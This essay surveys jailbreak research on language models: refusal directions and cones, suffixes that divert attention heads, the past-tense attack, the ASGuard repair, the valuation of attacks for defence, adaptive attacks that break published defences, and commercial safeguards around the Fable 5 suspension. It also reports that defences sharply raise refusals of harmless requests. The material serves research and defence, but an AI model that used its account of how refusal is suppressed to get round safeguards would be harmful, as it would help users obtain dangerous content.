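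However, even in this paper, a single direction didn't fully account for refusal. After the researchers removed the direction, the Llama 2 models with their default system prompts gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of one set of requests, far fewer than without those prompts. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts wasn't the whole reason.

Arditi and colleagues then used the direction to study optimised suffixes. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful instructions unaltered, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activations lined up with r using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the unaltered instructions and for those with the random suffix. With the working suffix, it fell to about the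 level of harmless instructions.

The cause lay partly in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but when the working suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed less to refusal. This explains GCG much more specifically than Wei and colleagues could, though the evidence comes from one small model and one suffix. The 2025 paper on suffixes as attention hijackers pursued the same idea.

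### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that a single direction controls refusal. They specified the effects a refusal direction should have, then used optimisation to search for directions with those effects, rather than averaging activations. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged.

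They found whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone consists of every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the b's are basic directions at right angles to one another and at least one λ is above zero. Every direction in the cone controls refusal to some extent. All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, although many directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Within the Qwen family, bigger models supported cones with more dimensions.

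Two directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism, since later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other in any layer, and found several. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the averaged direction. They also used GCG to search for suffixes that weakened one of these directions. The suffixes weakened it and broke refusal 36% of the time, so text alone can act on at least one direction other than the one Arditi and colleagues found.

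Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* by comparing different kinds of refusal. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, need abilities they lack, or treat them as human. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

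Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused nearly everything. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal, with one producing moral objections and another producing brief expressions of confusion. Removing the directions revealed clearer differences between them. In 27 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, removal undid less than a quarter of the model's refusals. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories undid between 69.5% and 87.1%, depending on the model.

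Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the activations down into simpler features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to a topic or style. So a single direction can be enough to control whether a model refuses, even though the model represents refusal in a more complicated way. The evidence comes mainly from small models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also points out that the original result came from English prompts.

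### Harm and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two kinds of prompts could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

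Researchers compared a model's activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model refused them. At the last formatting marker before the response, activations for refused requests were similar whether or not the requests were harmful. The pattern appeared in all three models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

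A further experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so an agreeable answer meant the request was harmful. Pushing the activations for harmless requests along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

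A 2023 study by Zou and colleagues found that suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues noted the disagreement, but both findings can be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

Zhao and colleagues applied their measurements to three kinds of jailbreak. Suffixes and ready-made prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harm signal stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so that a harmful request registered as harmless. The two signals can combine in four ways:

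| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Harmful request that the model refuses |
| High | Low | Some successful suffixes and templates |
| Low | Low | Harmless request that the model answers; some successful persuasion |
| Low | High | Harmless request that the model wrongly refuses |

The distinction suggests a defence that reads the harm signal and ignores whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, and compared it with the Llama Guard 3 classifier. On persuasion prompts that had already jailbroken the target models, Latent Guard caught between 41.6% and 75.0%, depending on the model, against 0% to 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard did worse on templates that had jailbroken Qwen2 7B, catching 53.5% against Llama Guard 3's 91.4%. It still worked after the researchers fine-tuned the models to accept harmful requests,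 because that training barely changed the harm signal.

As the table would lead one to expect, Latent Guard can't catch a jailbreak that makes a harmful request register as harmless, and it missed at least a quarter of the persuasion prompts on every model. The test also included no attacks aimed at the harm signal, although Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a search can target a chosen direction.

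### The past-tense attack, traced

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied the jailbreak that Andriushchenko and Flammarion discovered, which rewords requests in the past tense. They compared requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both tenses. In each of four open-weight models, they traced which components influenced the answer and found a small set of attention heads that mattered only when the attack succeeded.

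Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for randomly chosen heads. The heads matter, but most of the attack's success remained without them. The researchers also tested whether the activity of single heads in Llama 3.1 8B revealed a prompt's tense. Two of the strongest heads did so 73% and 77% of the time, well short of reliable. Park and colleagues conclude that the heads signal a historical question, which stops refusal from starting even though the model has detected the harm. That fits Zhao and colleagues' account, although these tests measured tense, not harm.

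Their repair, ASGuard, first learns how much to strengthen or weaken the vulnerable heads. It then trains the model to refuse past-tense requests with that adjustment in place, and removes the adjustment afterward. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning in which 30% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. "Wrongly refused" is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model declined.

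| Model | Attack success: original | ASGuard | Fine-tuning | Wrongly refused: original | ASGuard | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 8% | 3% | 28.9% | 66.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 8% | 0% | 12.9% | 70.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 19% | 0% | 70.5% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 9% | 8% | 43.5% | 69.2% | 91.8% |

ASGuard left general knowledge scores unchanged, but wrongful refusals more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen. Park and colleagues nonetheless describe the repair as surgical and say that it minimises over-refusal. They also tried plain fine-tuning on a mix with only 5% refusals, and a straight line between the results for the two mixes gives a rough estimate of how often fine-tuning would wrongly refuse requests at ASGuard's success rate. By that estimate, ASGuard wrongly refuses about 5 percentage points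 fewer requests than plain fine-tuning on Llama and about 20 fewer on Qwen and OLMo. Knowing which heads were involved reduced the over-refusal that came with the repair, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already found, without looking inside the model, the same trade-off between resisting attacks and over-refusing.

Other researchers' existing defences based on internal representations did no better in this test. Circuit Breakers stopped the past-tense attack completely on Llama, but the model then wrongly refused 84.8% of the harmless requests. On the other three models it lowered the attack's success by only 2 to 8 points. A method that steers activations towards refusal lowered it by 1 to 6 points on all four models. Research explaining how refusal works in general hasn't so far given developers a general fix.

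### Where the explanations came from

Attack papers deserve part of the credit for these findings, so their supporters can fairly count the explanations as a partial return on attack research.

Attacks can best claim credit for shallow alignment, the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening of a response, since the opening-phrase attack and GCG had both already relied on an agreeable opening. Qi and colleagues credit a 2024 jailbreak paper with noticing and exploiting a similar effect across tokens. But they also credit researchers outside safety, who had found that the differences between base and fine-tuned models fade as a text gets longer. Qi and colleagues themselves compared the models' predictions, explained why training stops at the opening, and tested whether deeper training helps, none of which required a new attack.

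Attack research contributed less to the discovery of the refusal direction. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nina Panickssery first proposed looking for it, and the project began as an attempt to understand refusal in Llama 2. The methods came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Attack research supplied lists of harmful requests and the method for producing the suffix that the researchers used as a probe after they had found the direction. The finding in turn led to a new technique for removing refusals from open-weight models.

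Wollschläger and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues likewise used attacks from 2023 and early 2024 as research tools. Some later studies need no attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction in two newer models to study why they refuse less when a multiple-choice question requires a one-letter answer, a format common in ordinary tests. ASGuard is the clearest case of an explanation that depended on a particular attack, because nobody would have looked for attention heads that respond to tense without the past-tense paper.

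These are only a handful of papers, but in all of them researchers found the explanation by comparing models or altering their activations, often with an attack that was already public. Another suffix method would give them one more example of something they can already study with GCG.

A new attack is more useful as a probe if it affects the model in an unfamiliar way. Researchers can check this on an open-weight model by measuring the harm and refusal signals. If the refusal signal drops while the harm signal stays high, the attack probably works much as some suffixes do. An attack that drew a harmful answer while both signals stayed high would be far more interesting, because under the current account the model should refuse. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed commercial model because they can't see its activations, and most of the measurements so far come from models with fewer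 than ten billion parameters.

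## What attacks are worth to defenders

Developers gain from a published attack when they use it to build a defence or to test one. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't directly measure either benefit, because researchers usually measure it on a model that nobody has defended against that attack.

### Sharing credit between attacks

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much attacks help developers build defences. A developer uses a set of attacks S to build a defended model, and the defence utility v(S) is that model's score on a set of safety tests, from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the model, the defence method and the tests, and can deduct points when the model refuses harmless requests. An attack's defence utility therefore depends on these choices, and the same attack may help one developer a great deal and another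 not at all.

Attacks often overlap, which makes it hard to value any one of them. Suppose that A and B are role-play prompts that teach a model the same thing, and that C is a cipher. Suppose also that a defence built from A, B or both has a utility of 0.4, and that adding C to any set of attacks raises the utility by 0.3. A is then worth 0.4 to a developer who has no other attacks, but nothing to one who already has B.

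The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average of what an attack adds over every order in which the developer could have obtained the attacks:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here n is the number of attacks, π is one of their n! possible orders (six for three attacks), and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of attacks that come before attack i in that order.

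| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The three values add up to 0.7, the utility of the whole set. A and B are each worth more than C when used alone, but each gets less credit because either could have replaced the other.

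The marginal return of one more paper is what its attack would add to the attacks already published. If B is the newest attack in the example, its marginal return is zero, although its Shapley value is 0.2. The Shapley value can also mislead a developer who has room for only a few attacks. If A and B had each been worth 0.7 alone, their Shapley values would be 0.35, above C's 0.3. A developer who chose the two attacks with the highest Shapley values would get A and B, with a combined utility of 0.7, while A and C would have given 1.0.

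### Ten known attacks and a small model

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether ASR predicts defence utility. They sorted published attacks into ten categories, including role-play, Base64, the past tense, little-used languages and optimised suffixes, and measured how often each category broke Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. For each category, they built a defence by adding demonstrations based on that category to the model's prompt. This method, called in-context defence, leaves the model's weights unchanged. They scored each defended model on separate tests.

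The ranking by ASR barely matched the ranking by utility, with a rank correlation of only 0.215. The paper highlights three categories.

| Category | ASR without a defence | Rank by ASR | Defence utility | Rank by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Banning the wording of refusals | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play attacks never broke the model, but demonstrations based on them produced the second-best defence. A developer who kept only successful attacks would have discarded the role-play ones.

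The ranks exaggerate the differences, however. The first and seventh categories are only 0.058 apart in utility, although their ASRs range from 0% to 62%. Perhaps the demonstrations mostly reminded the model to refuse harmful requests, so the type of attack they showed hardly mattered. The utility score in this experiment also seems to have counted only resistance to attack, so a defence that made the model refuse everything would have scored well.

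With only ten categories, the correlation of 0.215 has a rough 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.7, which is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The experiment shows that attack success rate can be a poor guide to how useful an attack is for defence, but not that it usually is.

### Choosing several attacks at once

A developer with a limited budget needs a good set of attacks, and the most useful individual attacks may not form one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Ministral-3-8B, another small model, again with in-context defence. This time the utility included a penalty for refusing harmless requests:

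$$U = 0.8\,s + 0.2\,(1 - o)$$

Here, s is the share of the model's original vulnerability that the defence removed, and o is the share of harmless requests that the model refused. The table compares ways of choosing two or four of the ten categories. The greedy search starts with the single most useful category, then repeatedly adds the one that raises utility most.

| How they chose the attacks | Two attacks | Four attacks |
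|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Most useful when used alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Greedy search | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing two attacks by ASR did worse than choosing at random, but choosing four by ASR did nearly as well as the greedy search and picked three of the same attacks. ASR was therefore a better guide here than the correlation on Llama would suggest. Choosing the attacks that were most useful individually worked badly both times, probably because they overlapped.

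These scores give little weight to over-refusal. A defence that refused every request would score 0.8, higher than any method in the two-attack column except the greedy search.

Calculating the Shapley values takes a lot of computation, because ten categories form 1,024 possible sets and each set requires a separate defence. With a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a defence that retrains the model, Zhou and colleagues measured 300 sets and trained a program to predict the rest. Trained on 150 of the measured sets, the program ranked the other 150 with a correlation of about 0.92 with their measured utilities. They could check the resulting Shapley values only on 90 simulated problems, where they knew the utility of every set.

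All three models are small and open-weight, and in-context defence is much simpler than the filters and training that protect commercial models. The ten attack categories were already public, so the experiments don't measure how much a newly discovered attack would help defenders. The test attacks also seem to come from the same ten categories as the demonstrations, so it's unclear how well the defences would work against other kinds of attack.

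### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, adapting for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. They point out that most researchers instead test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack with a small computing budget.

Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection. Adaptive attacks on the two that target jailbreaks succeeded on 98% and 100% of HarmBench requests. One of these two was Circuit Breakers, which Rando had named as a worthwhile target. Among the defences against prompt injection, one let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones, and the most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automatic graders can't explain these results.

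They also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants' perfect record depends on how many of them there were. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. The competition shows that a successful attack existed in every scenario, but it doesn't show that a typical attacker would find it.

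### Why old attacks overstate robustness

Let L be the list of attacks used in a test and let 𝒜 be every attack that somebody could attempt. A test on a fixed list usually reports the average on the left of this inequality, but a determined attacker cares about the maximum on the right:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a\in L}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in L}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

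A defence that learns to recognise all the published attacks can reduce their success rate to zero without becoming any better at stopping new ones. This can easily happen because researchers often train or tune a defence on published attacks and then report its results on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that hold attack success near zero on public tests are often among the easiest to break with an unfamiliar attack.

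This also limits how much old attacks help as training data. In image recognition, training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images gave little lasting protection. Classifiers became more robust when researchers searched for new alterations throughout training, but only against the kind they searched for. Developers of language models may therefore gain more from a method that keeps producing attacks than from the attacks it has already produced.

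Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, so breaking another of the same kind would surprise few readers. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of a repeat, gives a 13/14 (93%) chance that a thirteenth similar defence would also fail. Seeing it fail would convey about 0.1 bits of information. The test would still matter to anyone who planned to rely on that defence.

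The study assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power because it was designed to test whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. A defence that lengthens an attack from a few minutes to several weeks would count as broken, just like one that doesn't slow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. For companies with models on the market, the effort an attack takes may matter more than whether one exists.

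### Whether commercial models are harder to break

The research organisation FAR.AI estimated this cost for four commercial models in the week of 13 July 2026 and published the results in its *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and tested 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 that experts had put together. The test requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

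| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The two models that resisted are successors to those that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023. In that study, a single combination of simple techniques worked on most of the curated requests to each model. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a real improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either.

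Other companies haven't necessarily improved. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3 for biological requests. But in each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

A universal jailbreak could still exist even if the test finds none. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and FAR.AI puts the number of possible variants above 100 million. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, as Nasr and colleagues' did. It therefore resembles a very long fixed list of attacks, and FAR.AI describes passing it as a minimum standard. The test covers the subjects on which companies have spent the most effort, so the same models may be weaker on others.

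The researchers needed little invention to break the models that failed. Success rates for the experts' combinations of attacks and for random combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. FAR.AI concludes that expert guidance made the attacks more effective but didn't uncover different weaknesses. It also says that developers could prevent these failures by using publicly described methods that competitors already use and extending them to cover combinations of common attacks. A company whose models fail in this way would gain more from defending against published attacks than from learning about another one.

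### Classifiers and expert hours

Rando attributed most of the practical progress to the complexity of commercial systems, and much of Anthropic's protection is outside the model. In 2025 the company published Constitutional Classifiers, a method that Willison (2026) summarises in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. Developers write a constitution, a set of rules for which content the system allows and which it restricts. They use it to generate synthetic examples and train classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, they can update the rules and generate new examples. This defence depends less on published jailbreaks than one trained directly on them.

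The output classifier estimates how harmful the answer is after every token and can stop it partway through. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects an answer's opening words, so a check that continues past them covers a weakness that the training leaves.

Companies and governments also measure robustness by how many hours experts spend trying to break a model. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

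Hours of testing without success give only a lower limit on how long an attack takes. If testers would find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate but found none in 3,000 hours, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. The calculation assumes that the testers were as skilled and as free to experiment as the attackers the company worries about. Anthropic said the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, but did not give the exact number of hours or a comparable figure for its previous models.

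Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak also vary. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in one domain, while Anthropic means a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners are working on a shared definition. Until they agree on one, two claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may not mean the same thing.

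Protection of this kind inconveniences legitimate users. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured over-refusal in a fine-tuned model, and it also occurs in commercial systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

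### The suspension of Fable 5

Jailbreak resistance was a factor in the US government's order on 12 June 2026 to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but later confirmed that the order came after officials learned of the report by Amazon's researchers.

Press accounts support this. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

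The jailbreak was probably not the only consideration. Financial Express also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputed the claim. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the company was already in conflict with parts of the government, and that Jassy had reportedly raised broader concerns about advanced models. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic or unnamed officials.

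The government had some reason to take a bypass seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. The safeguards therefore made a general release acceptable, so any gap in them called for investigation.

But Amazon's finding did not show how large the gap was, since weaker models matched the results in Anthropic's tests. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's invitation and said the company wasn't paying her. Willison quotes her view that the model was working as intended, because the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, nearly all new releases would stop.

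Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it has the same weakness as any test on old attacks. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards before and after the change, judged them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

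### The evidence that officials lacked

A single report of a jailbreak helped take a commercial model away from customers around the world, so demand for evidence from attacks is high. To settle the dispute, officials and the company had to establish what the technique let an attacker do that other tools did not, rather than how often it worked.

Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level intended to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four criteria, which do not include attack success rate.

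| Criterion | What a typical attack paper provides |
|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing, unless the researchers compare the answers with those from other models and tools |
| Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the technique works on | Some evidence, if the ASR covers varied requests |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Some evidence, if the paper reports the attempt budget |
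| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique | No measurement, although publication raises the score |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, its rating is zero whatever the other scores, so the rating of an unchanged attack can fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

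Anthropic has an interest in this rule because the finding that led to the suspension would probably rate near the bottom under it. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, where testers can often check whether an exploit works. Judging capability gain would be harder for biological weapons, since few people can safely test the instructions. Still, the rule includes the comparison with other tools that most attack papers leave out.

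The draft's discoverability criterion gives researchers a reason to report jailbreaks privately. A technique gets the maximum score once it is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing the full method therefore makes a jailbreak more severe by Anthropic's measure, while a private report gives the company the same information. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.
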